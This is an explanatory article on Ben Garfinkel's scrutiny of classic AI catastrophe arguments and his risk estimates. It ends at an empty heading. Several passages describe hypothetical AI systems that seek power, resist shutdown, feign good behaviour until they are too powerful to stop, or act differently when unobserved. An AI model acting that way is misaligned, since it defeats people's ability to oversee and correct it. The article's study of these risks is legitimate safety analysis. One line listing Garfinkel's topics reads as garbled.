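# Ben Garfinkel on AI risk arguments and AI governance

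## Who is Ben Garfinkel, and why did he question the case for working on AI?

Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions can steer the effects of artificial intelligence. He leads the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation. He is known largely for arguing that work on AI risk deserves more people and money, but that the best-known arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe are weaker than they look. Few people in his field have argued for this position at length.

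He made this case as a member of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members are longtermists, who think effects on the far future should heavily influence what we do now. Longtermists worry most about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. By 2018, many of them saw advanced AI as a likely cause of such a catastrophe, and some were changing careers because of it. Garfinkel shared their interest in AI and wanted to know how good their reasons were.

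Garfinkel graduated in 2016 from Yale University, where he studied physics as well as mathematics and philosophy. According to Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he then worked as a researcher at the Centre for Effective Altruism before moving to GovAI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He had also just begun a DPhil, Oxford's doctorate, in international relations. His thesis was on the role of economic growth in promoting international security, according to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*. By May 2023 he was GovAI's acting director, and he is now its Executive Director. When he introduced himself on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020, he listed "the obvious impossibility of building machines that are larger than humans" among his topics, along with surveillance, privacy and the balance between offense and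 defense.

### The classic argument

Garfinkel set out to examine what he calls the classic arguments, which come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and earlier essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Versions differ, but the outline Garfinkel gave Lempel and colleagues has three steps.

1. Researchers build an AI system about as capable as a person, and a far more capable one follows soon after. They might run the first system on much more computing power, so that it thinks faster, or the system might rewrite its own code, become better at AI research as a result, and improve itself again. Such a sudden jump, far above the earlier trend, is a discontinuity. It leaves a single system with more power than any person or any other machine.
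2. That system could have almost any goal, because great capability does not bring good values with it. This claim is the orthogonality thesis.
3. Most goals give a system reason to seek resources and power and to avoid being shut down, since both help with nearly any aim. This claim is instrumental convergence, and it makes harming people useful to a system that has nothing against them.

In the standard illustration, the owner of a paperclip factory gives a superintelligent system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that more resources mean more paperclips, so it starts to take other people's. It also works out that people will try to switch it off once they notice, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it acts to stop them. The story is meant to suggest that a harmless-looking goal can turn out badly when a competent enough system pursues it, not to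 forecast what will happen.

Garfinkel concentrated on this version of the worry for several reasons. Bostrom spends more than a hundred pages on it, while in 2020 most of the newer arguments consisted of a few blog posts. It had also drawn many people into the field, including Garfinkel. *Superintelligence* first got him interested in AI, and he wanted to know how justified he had been in finding it convincing.

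### The 2018 talk

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, presented his doubts to effective altruists at the EA Global conference in London. AI still received only about 5% of the grants of the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's leading funder, and most people in surveys of the community did not rank it first. But the organisations that gave career advice were promoting it heavily, and interest was growing faster than for most other causes. He thought people should check whether their original reasons for working on AI still held before they committed more to it.

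Garfinkel began with the argument that he thought contributed most to the intuitive appeal of working on AI. The argument is that the future matters most, technology will probably make it very different, and AI stands out among the technologies that could do so, so working on AI is a good way to influence the future. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. A technology can be enormously important without giving anyone leverage, which is the ability to change the far future in a lasting and foreseeably good way. People have leverage only if something could turn out in more than one way and the result would then last.

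Garfinkel's example was an Englishman in 1780 who somehow knows that industry is about to transform the world and wants the transformation to go well for people living today. It is hard to say what this man should do, or what anyone present when the wheel, steel or electricity first came into use should have done. When Howie Lempel, who conducted the 2020 interview, pressed him for suggestions, Garfinkel offered a few, such as helping the better country take the lead or spreading inventions faster. He did not put much faith in them. England dominated the world through industry, but two hundred years later its position had faded.

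In 2023 he explained more fully why the great transitions of the past seem to have left so little room for choice. Farming societies could take land from hunter-gatherers, and states that held back from industry exposed themselves to colonisation and other pressure, so competition determined the outcome. Even if everyone in 10,000 BC had foreseen the autocratic empires that agriculture would bring and had agreed on a 5,000-year moratorium, someone would eventually have started farming.

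A questioner in London suggested that AI must be different from earlier technologies, since it is a machine for solving problems. Garfinkel agreed that people may hand over more and more responsibility to machines until they can no longer take it back, and that this would be a real turning point. But he doubted that it was near, and if the handover takes a thousand years, people today can do little about how it ends. Readers of the transcript of Garfinkel's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* on the Effective Altruism Forum gave two other reasons why AI might be different. One was that an AI accident might kill everyone, which nobody could have said of steam engines, and that safety research can make such an accident less likely. This works only if the accident is reasonably probable to begin with, so it depends on the classic argument. The other was that a powerful AI, unlike a wheel,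 can be made in many ways, so early choices might stick because switching is hard. That is a fair point about decades, but it is much less clear that the difficulty of switching could hold a design in place for as long as longtermists have in mind.

Garfinkel then turned to more specific reasons for thinking that AI offers leverage, which he grouped under instability, lock-in and accidents.

The worry about instability is that AI makes a war between great powers, or some other collapse, more likely. Countries already compete over the technology. A leading state may take risks when a rival is catching up, and new weapons may favour the attacker or lead to accidental escalation. In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel described how AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Two nuclear powers deter each other as long as each can strike back after an attack. If autonomous underwater drones could track a country's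 submarines, that country would be less sure it could retaliate. He considered such concerns plausible but badly under-researched, so he would not assume that AI is destabilising at all. He later noted that hypersonic missiles might matter as much as AI over the next couple of decades, and that scholars of international relations have great trouble proving what caused any given war. He also raised a reservation he called "somewhat callous", that a mid-sized war, however terrible, may have no effect on the far future. The longtermist argument therefore depends on instability of an extreme kind.

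Lock-in means that some decision about AI, or the outcome of some contest over it, becomes permanent. People who expect it point to the US Constitution or the settlement after the Second World War. Garfinkel objects that lasting cases are rare, and that cases where anyone could have predicted the good option are even rarer. The major religions have lasted for thousands of years, but ancient Egypt also dominated its region for thousands of years, and little of its culture has much influence now. It is also hard to know what to make permanent when everything around it will change. In 2020 he described one way AI could break this pattern. Once people write their values and institutions into software and step back from running things, the result might be far harder to alter than a constitution. He was unsure whether anything decided today would last until then.

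On accidents, Garfinkel agreed that engineers find it hard to make AI systems behave as intended in all circumstances, and that failures will matter more as the systems take on more responsibility. But he questioned the step from there to an accident that derails civilisation. Little had been published in support of that step, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hardly any expert had criticised the argument point by point, and many AI researchers who met a summary of it found it implausible. He also objected to steps within the argument itself, and later developed these objections at much greater length. He cautioned that he was not a technical researcher and that none of his points was decisive. People in the field had also told him of other arguments that nobody had yet written down.

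Despite these doubts, he did not advise against working on AI. He knew of no cause that came with a high assurance of long-term impact, so a plausible path to impact was enough to put AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas". The field was also tiny, with fewer than a hundred people in the world, by his count, working on these problems with the very long run in mind. He contrasted AI with nuclear war, which has nearly happened. Nobody can be more than 99% sure that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war, so the value of preventing one has a rough lower bound. He could find no such bound for AI, but still thought it was possibly the most promising area of all. He also rejected the view that AI risk is too far off to bother with, since nobody can be confident about when the technology will arrive.

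The part of the talk that has perhaps aged best is Garfinkel's warning about his audience's own reasoning. People enjoy discussing AI, and they enjoy the contrarian claim that it is the world's most important problem. Interest in it had become part of the community's culture. Outside sceptics seldom engaged, and people who try to influence the distant future cannot check whether they are succeeding. Garfinkel said that these conditions called for watching for "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons for the interest keep changing. He compared drift to a check-engine light, because it suggests that motivated reasoning may be at work but does not prove it. When someone asked whether he had seen it happen, he said he had seen it in himself. Existential accidents had first drawn him to AI, and he now gave relatively more weight to instability.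 He added that this might have been a sensible change of mind, which is why drift is hard to diagnose.

### Automation and the future of democracy

Instability is one of the structural risks of AI, which are harms from how AI changes politics, work or competition without any system malfunctioning. Garfinkel kept returning to these risks. In *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, an interview that Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti published on their podcast Hear This Idea on 13 May 2023, he said he would perhaps give several of them more than a 10% chance. One was that democracy suffers when machines can do the work of the police and human labour loses its value. He also found it plausible that people will handle ethical questions about AI systems badly, including whether such systems can be conscious. He thought these harms more likely than a catastrophe from unsafe AI, but he gave the catastrophe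 higher priority because he could see more clearly what might be done about it.

The reasoning about democracy goes back to Garfinkel's (2021) blog essay *Is democracy a fad?*, which starts from the historical record. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time most were dictatorships. Democracy has been common for about two hundred years, and trends of that length often reverse. Some Greek city-states came close to full democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it, and witch-hunting spread through early modern Europe and disappeared over a similar span. Christianity and Islam show that a trend can last far longer, but someone who knew only the dates would have little reason to expect democracy to last.

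Garfinkel next asks why democracy spread when it did, and borrows an answer from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy because it takes power from them. Before industrialisation they could lose nearly everything, since their wealth lay in land, which is easy to confiscate and divide. A factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites also gain from some redistribution, such as schools that give them educated workers. And they have more to fear from refusing reform, because workers crowd into cities, go on strike and serve in mass armies.

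Full automation would undo much of this. Strikes and draft resistance would lose their force if nobody needed workers or soldiers, and machines could put down protests. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few live on investments, so voters would have strong reason to demand radical redistribution, from which the rich would get nothing back. On this view, the present period between industrialisation and automation happens to favour democracy. On the other side, Garfinkel mentions that elites in a vastly richer world might object less to sharing their wealth, and that automation could entrench democratic institutions as easily as dictatorial ones.

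He also estimated the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming that at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves. He first put it at 4 in 5, then lowered it to 65% after reflection and comments from readers, and described the new figure as mostly made up. For the next few decades, he expected democracy to keep spreading.

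One reader objected that Garfinkel had treated the birth of democracy and its survival as the same problem. Once a democracy is established, its norms, its political institutions and the role of its army change in ways that help sustain it, so it may outlive the conditions that produced it. Garfinkel accepted that this could matter but doubted that it would hold for centuries. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), a *Journal of Democracy* article that was not a response to him, gives the objection some support. In its evidence from 1920 to 2019, democratic backsliding was followed by survival more often than by breakdown, and high levels of economic development did most to sustain competition between parties. But if wealth protects democracy because rich economies depend on educated workers who can organise, that protection will end when those economies no longer need the workers. The evidence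 cannot settle whether this is the reason, because human labour kept its value throughout the period.

### How people received the talk

Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recalled in 2020 that the talk had "created a stir". This was partly accidental, because the transcript first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum under the Centre for Effective Altruism's account, without Garfinkel's name in the headline, and at least one startled reader mistook it for an official statement. Commenters on the Forum were mostly appreciative, and one praised the talk as the kind of self-scepticism the movement should encourage, though some disputed his reading of the classic texts.

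The most telling response came from someone who believed in the risk. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* was posted on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated these arguments. The writer's main lesson was that "We have no good critics." Prominent sceptics such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so obviously misguided that they saw no point in a detailed reply. The writer also agreed with Garfinkel about justification drift. For example, the case made by Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had come to rely more on newer ideas, such as the tendency of machine-learning systems to pick up concepts that resemble human ones but are deeply flawed. The writer thought these arguments were good but far from conclusive. The writer disagreed with Garfinkel about leverage, arguing that our actions may affect the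 far future in ways we can hardly predict, but that the stakes are so large that acting on a best guess is often still worthwhile.

In the discussion below the post, one commenter described a serious critic as someone who knows the arguments of *Superintelligence* well, takes the problem seriously enough to say what should be done about it and when, and expects to receive replies and respond to them. Another asked when a shortage of good critics becomes evidence that a position is right. The best reply was that it depends on how many people have examined the position. If a claim that everyone uses daily has no good critics, it is probably true. The claims about AI had received far less scrutiny, and Garfinkel spent part of the next two years examining the classic argument step by step.

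## Where does he think the classic argument for AI catastrophe fails?

Garfinkel presented the results of that examination in the interview that Lempel and colleagues published in July 2020. He had recorded it about a year earlier and later redid parts of it. He also answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that July, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, and returned to the subject in 2023 on Hear This Idea. He doubts that a sudden leap in capability will happen. He accepts the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence as people usually state them, but thinks that neither comes close to establishing a high risk.

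### The sudden leap

Garfinkel calls the scenario behind the first step the "brain in a box". In it, the world has little advanced AI until one group builds a very general system, which soon surpasses everything else. If progress is gradual instead, many systems with limited abilities come into use in different areas, and over the years they become more capable and more general. Nobody could then say which day human-level AI arrived. The systems might also stay fairly specialised, because a tool made for one job often does it better than a general one.

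In a draft, *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Garfinkel separates two claims that people often call by the same name, "hard takeoff". The first is "sudden emergence", a term he coined according to Issawiki's *Sudden emergence*. It is the claim that AI systems will remain mostly inconsequential until one jump produces an extremely capable one. The second is "explosive aftermath", the claim that progress becomes explosively fast once human-level AI exists. An explosion could also follow slow progress towards human-level AI, and people would then enter it with years of experience of slightly weaker systems.

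One reason for doubting the brain in a box is the size of the leap, which Garfinkel compared in 2023 to an economy growing a thousandfold in a day after nothing interesting had been happening. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports his scepticism. Single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare, and the project found the arguments that AI will be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Fin Moorhouse, one of his interviewers on Hear This Idea, mentioned evolution as a possible precedent, since brains improved continuously but humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. Garfinkel replied that progress has sped up before in various fields, but never on the scale the classic texts describe.

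He puts more weight on his objection to how those texts explain the leap. They emphasise a system that keeps rewriting its own code, but modern AI does not improve like this. Programmers write code that sets up a training process, which gradually adjusts the system using huge amounts of data and computing power. Better code makes training more effective, but changing a line does not instantly make the system smarter. Garfinkel remarked that if someone leaked the training code of a leading system, people would not care that much. He allowed that a leap might happen anyway, but the classic texts would then be right by luck, or because reasoning about one kind of AI happened to carry over to another.

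Much of Garfinkel's optimism depends on progress being gradual. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, a system might look harmless at the start of a single training run and take over the world by the end. With gradual progress, he expects a great many training runs over several years, for many different systems. If a training method tends to produce deceptive systems, some of them will probably try to deceive people and fail before any can do great damage, and developers can then change the method. He does not count on rival AI systems to keep each other in check, because if most of them were willing to wipe out humanity, people would be no safer than endangered gorillas living among warring human communities.

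A reader named Elliot asked how large a leap a catastrophe requires. He argued that even with fairly smooth progress, the first group to build a human-level system might be months ahead of the second. Its system could take over managing all the specialised AI tools already in use, and do it faster and better than people can. Garfinkel answered that people would automate this kind of management gradually too, so nobody would gain it all at once. But he admitted he did not know how uneven progress would have to be before one group could get far ahead. This is a large gap in his case, because a lead of months is much easier to imagine than a leap in a day.

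Others defend the brain in a box by expecting a different kind of AI. Garfinkel reasons from machine learning as it exists, so his objection would be weaker if someone discovered a far more powerful approach. *Foom and doom 1*, a LessWrong post, takes this possibility seriously. It concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but gives wheeled suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 as exceptions. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but wheels make a suitcase only somewhat better, and the scenario needs an overlooked idea that changes almost everything.

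### Fast progress without a leap

AI companies now use their own models to write code and help with experiments, which weakens part of Garfinkel's objection. He was right that AI systems do not improve by editing themselves, but a model can help design and run the training of its successor, and that also creates a feedback loop.

Even so, the feedback loop is more likely to produce fast but gradual progress than a leap by one "brain in a box" system, because each round still needs a new training run with large amounts of data and computing power. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous.

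Garfinkel was counting on gradual progress to allow several years of trial and error, but even gradual progress could be too fast for that. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another. If the years of trial and error shrink to months, people might notice every warning sign and still have too little time to act.

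### Goals and capabilities

Garfinkel accepts the orthogonality thesis in principle, but he rejects the idea, often paired with it, that engineers will first create a powerful mind and then have to give it the right goals in limited time.

In practice, he argues, an AI system's goals and capabilities develop together during training. Suppose a developer trains a house-cleaning robot in simulation and rewards it only for minimising dust. The developer may not see at first why this is a bad goal, but the robot's behaviour will soon make it obvious. Garfinkel thinks this will happen well before the robot could learn to take over the world, and probably before it learns to operate a doorknob. Nobody can sell a robot like that, so to make it useful the developer also has to find a better way of teaching it what people want.

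One reader doubted that goals and capabilities are so closely linked, arguing that most of the progress behind the chess computer Deep Blue came from general advances in computing, and that psychopaths have unusual values without lacking ability. Garfinkel agreed that goals and capabilities can vary independently to some degree. For example, a minus sign in the right place might turn Deep Blue into a program that tries to lose and is fairly good at it. But he argued that when a learning algorithm updates a system, or a mutation alters a brain, the change often affects both capabilities and goals.

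For an accidental catastrophe to happen, a training method that looked promising would then have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and people would have to miss the method's flaws until such a system existed. Garfinkel doubts that either would happen. Elliot pointed out that a system might seem well behaved until it became too powerful to stop, a problem called deceptive misalignment. Garfinkel's confidence that people would notice the flaws depends on such deception being rare or leaving early signs.

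Wei Dai, who had long written about AI risk on LessWrong, argued that entanglement could make matters worse. He reasoned that if people can choose a system's goals separately from its capabilities, disaster happens only if they cannot work out the right goals, but if the two are entangled, people might know which goals they want and still be unable to build a powerful system that has them. Dai was also unconvinced that goals and capabilities are entangled, and thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was evidence against it. Garfinkel replied that GPT-3's goal, to the extent that it had one, was to produce text that would not look surprising on the internet, and that training had given it this goal and the skill to achieve it together.

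He accepted Dai's main point but was not very worried by it. He expected developers to master building systems that learn what people want before they could build a superintelligent agent, because so many useful products need such systems. If they had not, no sane person would have a reason to deploy a superintelligent agent, since it would obviously be dangerous. He could then think of only two routes to extinction, and he considered both unlikely. A state might build such an agent as a doomsday weapon, or a group that wanted to destroy humanity might obtain one. But a state would be more likely to survive using nuclear weapons, and it would struggle to convince rivals that an untested machine could do so much damage. Very few people want to destroy the world, and governments would have unusually strong reasons to stop them.

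This answer assumes that developers will know when a system is dangerous. A company that saw a small chance of disaster might well go ahead anyway if it expected a large profit and had a competitor close behind, and Dai's worry would then still apply in a more ordinary form.

### From possible designs to actual ones

Instrumental convergence is a claim about what most possible goals would give a system reason to do. Garfinkel does not necessarily disagree with it, but he objects to the inference that the systems people actually build will tend to behave this way. Most possible aeroplane designs have some windows open, but airlines do not fly such planes, because engineers do not pick designs at random.

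On Hear This Idea, he imagined training a toy train to stop just before a fork in the track by giving it negative feedback whenever it stops too early or too late. The train probably learns this quite easily, even though most of the places it might prefer to end up lie beyond the fork. He then imagined a million forks, with tracks running all over the world and some ending in Antarctica or in space. Almost every possible preference now gives the train a reason to go past the original stopping point, but the trainer still gives the same feedback at the same place, and the train is no harder to train. The share of possible goals that favour a behaviour therefore doesn't show, by itself, how hard it is to train a system out of that behaviour.

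The trainer can test the train at the spot where it needs to stop, but nobody can safely test an AI system by letting it become the most powerful agent on Earth. Elliot made a similar point when he asked whether any training environment could resemble that situation. So the train example shows that counting possible goals is not enough to establish danger, but it does not show that training will succeed. Garfinkel claims only the first of these. He thinks further arguments might establish the danger, but that the classic texts did not make them.

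The objection also depends on his view of the first step. Luca Righetti, the other interviewer, observed that developers can select good designs only if they have time to try several, and that a sudden leap might leave the world with whatever they built first. Garfinkel agreed that a longer process gives people more chances to notice mistakes in their feedback.

Thorstad (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Garfinkel's in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The argument that AI systems will disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and Thorstad finds that none of the leading defences establishes one that is strong enough.

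Competition might still favour dangerous designs. Elliot argued that a system that gathers power and will kill to reach its goals has more options than one that refuses to, so if many groups are building advanced AI, the first to build a power-seeking system could gain a huge advantage. This reply is especially strong against Garfinkel because it resembles his own account of how competition spread farming, even though people may have preferred to hunt and gather. But the comparison is imperfect, because farming gave farmers an advantage, while an AI system that seizes power for itself gives none to the company that made it. The danger is more serious if developers want a system that pursues power on their behalf but cannot tell whether it will stay loyal.

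Moorhouse found examples such as the train and the aeroplane "hand wavy". If abstract reasoning about the future of AI has a poor record, he suggested, people should be wary of Garfinkel's counterarguments too and should not change their views much in either direction without more evidence. Garfinkel thought this was roughly right, and that much depends on a person's initial view. Someone who starts out thinking a catastrophe very unlikely needs strong reasons to change their mind, and the classic argument has too many gaps to provide them. Even so, he thought it should make such a person more worried. Most supposed threats to humanity, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, are supported by no argument nearly as good.

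### Disputes over the whole critique

Dai also objected to one of Garfinkel's slides, which implied that people had only recently noticed the problems with the classic arguments. Dai had discussed several of them on LessWrong. Garfinkel said he had not meant that nobody had noticed them before, and pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano helped change many people's minds with a 2018 post arguing against a sudden leap, which revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone could not have written that post in the mid-2000s.

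Others had raised these objections before Garfinkel, which makes it harder to explain why so many people found the classic argument convincing for so long. He was unsure of the reason. In 2020 he noted that machine learning had largely replaced older methods by the time *Superintelligence* came out. In 2023 he was more lenient toward Bostrom, saying that Bostrom had written the book before machine learning became dominant.

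In 80 minutes of video, a presenter at the AISafety.com Reading Group argued that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacks do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's published debate with Hanson. The presenter also complained that a spoken interview gives no references and makes it hard to tell which claim is under attack. If Bostrom never made an argument, refuting it does not weaken his book. The refutation may still matter to people who changed careers because of a simpler version of the argument, and Garfinkel was partly concerned with how others had presented the risk.

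Lempel asked what would happen if specialised AI systems became very good at programming AI, and Garfinkel replied more broadly about AI doing science. The presenter thought the question deserved a better answer, and Lempel later agreed that it would have been useful to press Garfinkel. Now that AI companies use their models in AI research, this looks like one of the most important questions in the interview.

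Another commenter, Sammy, thought Garfinkel had found the right gaps but described them wrongly. Sammy saw the classic claims as correct in the abstract but applied too directly to the real world, for example by assuming that fast progress must happen suddenly and in one particular system. Sammy compared the classic texts to the early stage of a science, when a vague picture is sound but incomplete. This distinction affects how far people should trust later arguments about AI risk, because those arguments can build on the early claims if they were a good foundation, but if the claims were false, people have reason to distrust the kind of reasoning that produced them.

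Garfinkel largely accepted the claims of orthogonality and instrumental convergence but objected to the conclusions people drew from them. He thought the claim of a sudden leap, however, might be plainly false. He still saw a sound intuition in the classic argument. If people build systems more powerful than themselves, and the systems' goals differ from theirs in some subtle but important way, nobody may be able to stop the systems from doing harm. This intuition does not depend on a sudden leap, but it needs an explanation of why developers would fail to notice or correct the difference. Garfinkel was not sure that anyone could turn it into a rigorous argument, though he expected to still see some merit in it even if the newer attempts also failed.

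## How likely does he think an AI catastrophe is, and why?

Garfinkel's estimates of the risk from AI rose between 2020 and 2022. In July 2020 a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked him how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century, and he answered "something in the .1%-1% range". He had already said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that his estimate had dropped by an order of magnitude, so another reader inferred that it had started between 1% and 10%. That reader suggested a rule of thumb of about 10% for people who are convinced by the classic arguments, and about 1% for people who reject them but still expect AI to become very powerful. Garfinkel said these were roughly his own figures. His 2020 estimate was well below that of the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* gives about 10% for unaligned AI. A reader who collected such estimates had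 found only one lower than Garfinkel's. Garfinkel still thought the risk was more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

By June 2022 his figure was several times higher. In a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he put the chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its developers want) causes an existential catastrophe this century in the "low-to-mid-single-digits", and added that his views were volatile. In 2023 he said on the podcast Hear This Idea that he switched between low and mid single digits, and that "low to mid single digits" had been his usual answer for the past six months or so.

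He didn't explain the rise, either in the footnote or in that answer. The wording of the questions can't explain it. The 2020 question covered every way AI might cause a catastrophe over a hundred years, including deliberate misuse. The 2022 figure covered only misaligned AI over a shorter period, so it should have been lower if his views hadn't changed.

Garfinkel would not put much weight on any of these numbers. Someone who gives a coin a 92% chance of landing heads, with no special knowledge of the coin, is probably making a mistake. He thinks it is much harder to call an estimate of AI risk a mistake, because nobody knows what probability to start from or how far a given piece of evidence should move it. He also found it odd that machine-learning researchers, when surveyed, gave roughly a 5% to 15% chance of a really horrible outcome and carried on as before. Going by those answers,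 many people who do not work on the problem report more pessimistic beliefs than he does.

### Carlsmith's argument and Garfinkel's review

In 2020 Garfinkel did not think anyone had properly worked out the arguments that were replacing the classic ones. One influential argument, about "mesa-optimization", was that training an AI system to score well might give it a goal of its own that leads to good scores during training but different behavior afterwards. Supporters compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who care about many other things. Garfinkel admitted that such arguments might count against his intuition that a method for teaching AI human preferences would have to be terrible to produce a mass murderer. But the case rested on little more than one paper and a few blog posts, and it was unclear whether such systems would arise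 in practice.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, stated the argument much more fully. He relied less than earlier writers on a sudden leap in capability, and he listed Garfinkel among the critics whose objections he wanted to take into account. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. Each of its six premises assumes the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of catastrophe by 2070.

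Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the draft and give their own estimates of the risk, which Carlsmith (2021) compiled in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Garfinkel's estimate was 0.4%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 30% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
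| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 15% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 50% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
| All six | about 5% | 0.4% |

The two totals differ by a factor of nearly 13. Garfinkel's doubts about when the technology will arrive and how hard it is to make safe together account for a factor of almost six. A belief in faster progress could not by itself have produced his later estimate, because his total would still have been only about 1.4% if he had been certain that people could build these systems by 2070.

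Only two of the reviewers gave a lower figure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was at the other extreme, putting the risk above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he called Carlsmith's 5% much too low. He also distrusted the method, arguing that a long chain of premises makes catastrophe seem to require many things to go wrong, when one could equally list all the things that have to go right for humanity to survive. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report.

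Garfinkel reviewed the report by answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but thought its section on instrumental convergence was the least convincing. The section that changed his mind most explained why people might use systems they know to be misaligned. The benefits could be very large if the system behaves well, competitors may be close behind, and when many groups decide independently, one of them is likely to misjudge the danger. He thereby partly conceded a point he had disputed in a 2020 reply to Wei Dai, where he said no sane person would have a reason to deploy an obviously dangerous system. His 0.4% estimate is still within the range he gave in 2020.

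He had two further doubts, about what the dangerous system would be and what it would do. Carlsmith wrote of "an AI system" that automates a task such as engineering, but no single person does large-scale engineering. Thousands of people and many pieces of software developed the International Space Station. If AI takes over such work as a large collection of separate systems, the danger may lie in how they interact, and a flaw in the training of any one of them may matter less. Garfinkel was more optimistic about that case, partly because keeping humans involved at certain points would help more. Carlsmith agreed that the distinction mattered, but replied that developers might face both problems.

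Garfinkel was also unsure what it means for humanity to lose power permanently. Extinction or imprisonment by a government of machines would count, but he struggled to picture less extreme cases. In a Forum post under his username, bgarfinkel, he argued that humanity has never controlled its future, since nobody chose the states, slavery and disease that followed farming. He suggested clearer versions of the worry. For example, even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives, or humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control. Either could happen even if AI systems do roughly what their users intend, so someone could fear these outcomes without thinking alignment is the main problem.

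### Real aversion or mere waiting

He and Carlsmith differed most on the premise about how hard it is to make these systems safe. On Hear This Idea, Garfinkel explained his view by starting with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies already used. People rate a chatbot's answers, for example on whether they are helpful or true, and training shifts the chatbot towards highly rated answers. Suppose developers keep doing this as systems become far more capable, and consistently penalise anything violent or deceptive. The systems might end up not doing violent things, or they might become deceptively misaligned, avoiding violence only while someone can stop them. He thought others dismissed the first possibility too quickly, though he would "absolutely not recommend" that anyone rely on it.

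His main evidence is human evolution, which many people cite for the opposite conclusion. Natural selection worked against people who set themselves and their families on fire, and people today avoid doing so because they don't want to, not because they have calculated that it would be bad for their genes. Violence is a harder case because it was often advantageous. Garfinkel roughly estimates that before agriculture there was at least one killing for every ten people who lived. Yet most people now have a strong aversion to killing, and armies have to work to overcome it. The aversion even extends to acts that evolution had little or no chance to select against. Drone operators develop post-traumatic stress, and few people would kill a chimpanzee with their bare hands for $10, even if nobody would ever know. Developers can penalise violence, including its milder forms, much more consistently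 than evolution did, so AI systems might acquire a stronger aversion than people have.

But Garfinkel also finds reasons for worry in the same history. Some people seem to have no aversion to killing, and some have burned themselves to death in protest. Evolution has also produced preferences nobody would have predicted. He pointed out that some effective altruists care about the welfare of digital minds in other galaxies billions of years from now. A long training process might likewise give AI systems strange goals, and leave some of them with weaker inhibitions than their developers had hoped for. Nobody can explain very well why a large model produces one output and not another, and people may supervise these systems less as the work exceeds human abilities. Garfinkel said that feeling calm about this would be overconfident.

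The drone example shows a weakness in the reassuring half of the analogy. Garfinkel noted that people are less averse to killing by drone than with their hands, probably because it is less like the killing that evolution punished. A chance to seize power over the whole world would resemble anything in an AI's training even less than a drone strike resembles a fist fight. So the analogy makes it plausible that training produces some real aversion, but it is little help in judging whether the aversion would hold in that situation, where it matters most. Experiments face a similar difficulty. If a model behaves worse when nobody appears to be watching, that is evidence that it has been waiting for a chance to misbehave, but if it behaves equally well, it may have recognised the test.

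A system that is waiting to act also needs an opportunity. Moorhouse observed that a system that tried to take over half the world would get very bad feedback from the other half, so trying makes sense only if it is nearly certain to succeed. Garfinkel added that people could ask older AI systems for help, such as a trustworthy "GPT-7" that advises them on a dangerous "GPT-8". He thought people underrated the chance of a period in which developers learn how to fix deceptive systems before those systems can do irreversible damage.

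### Why he expects scrutiny to lower the estimate

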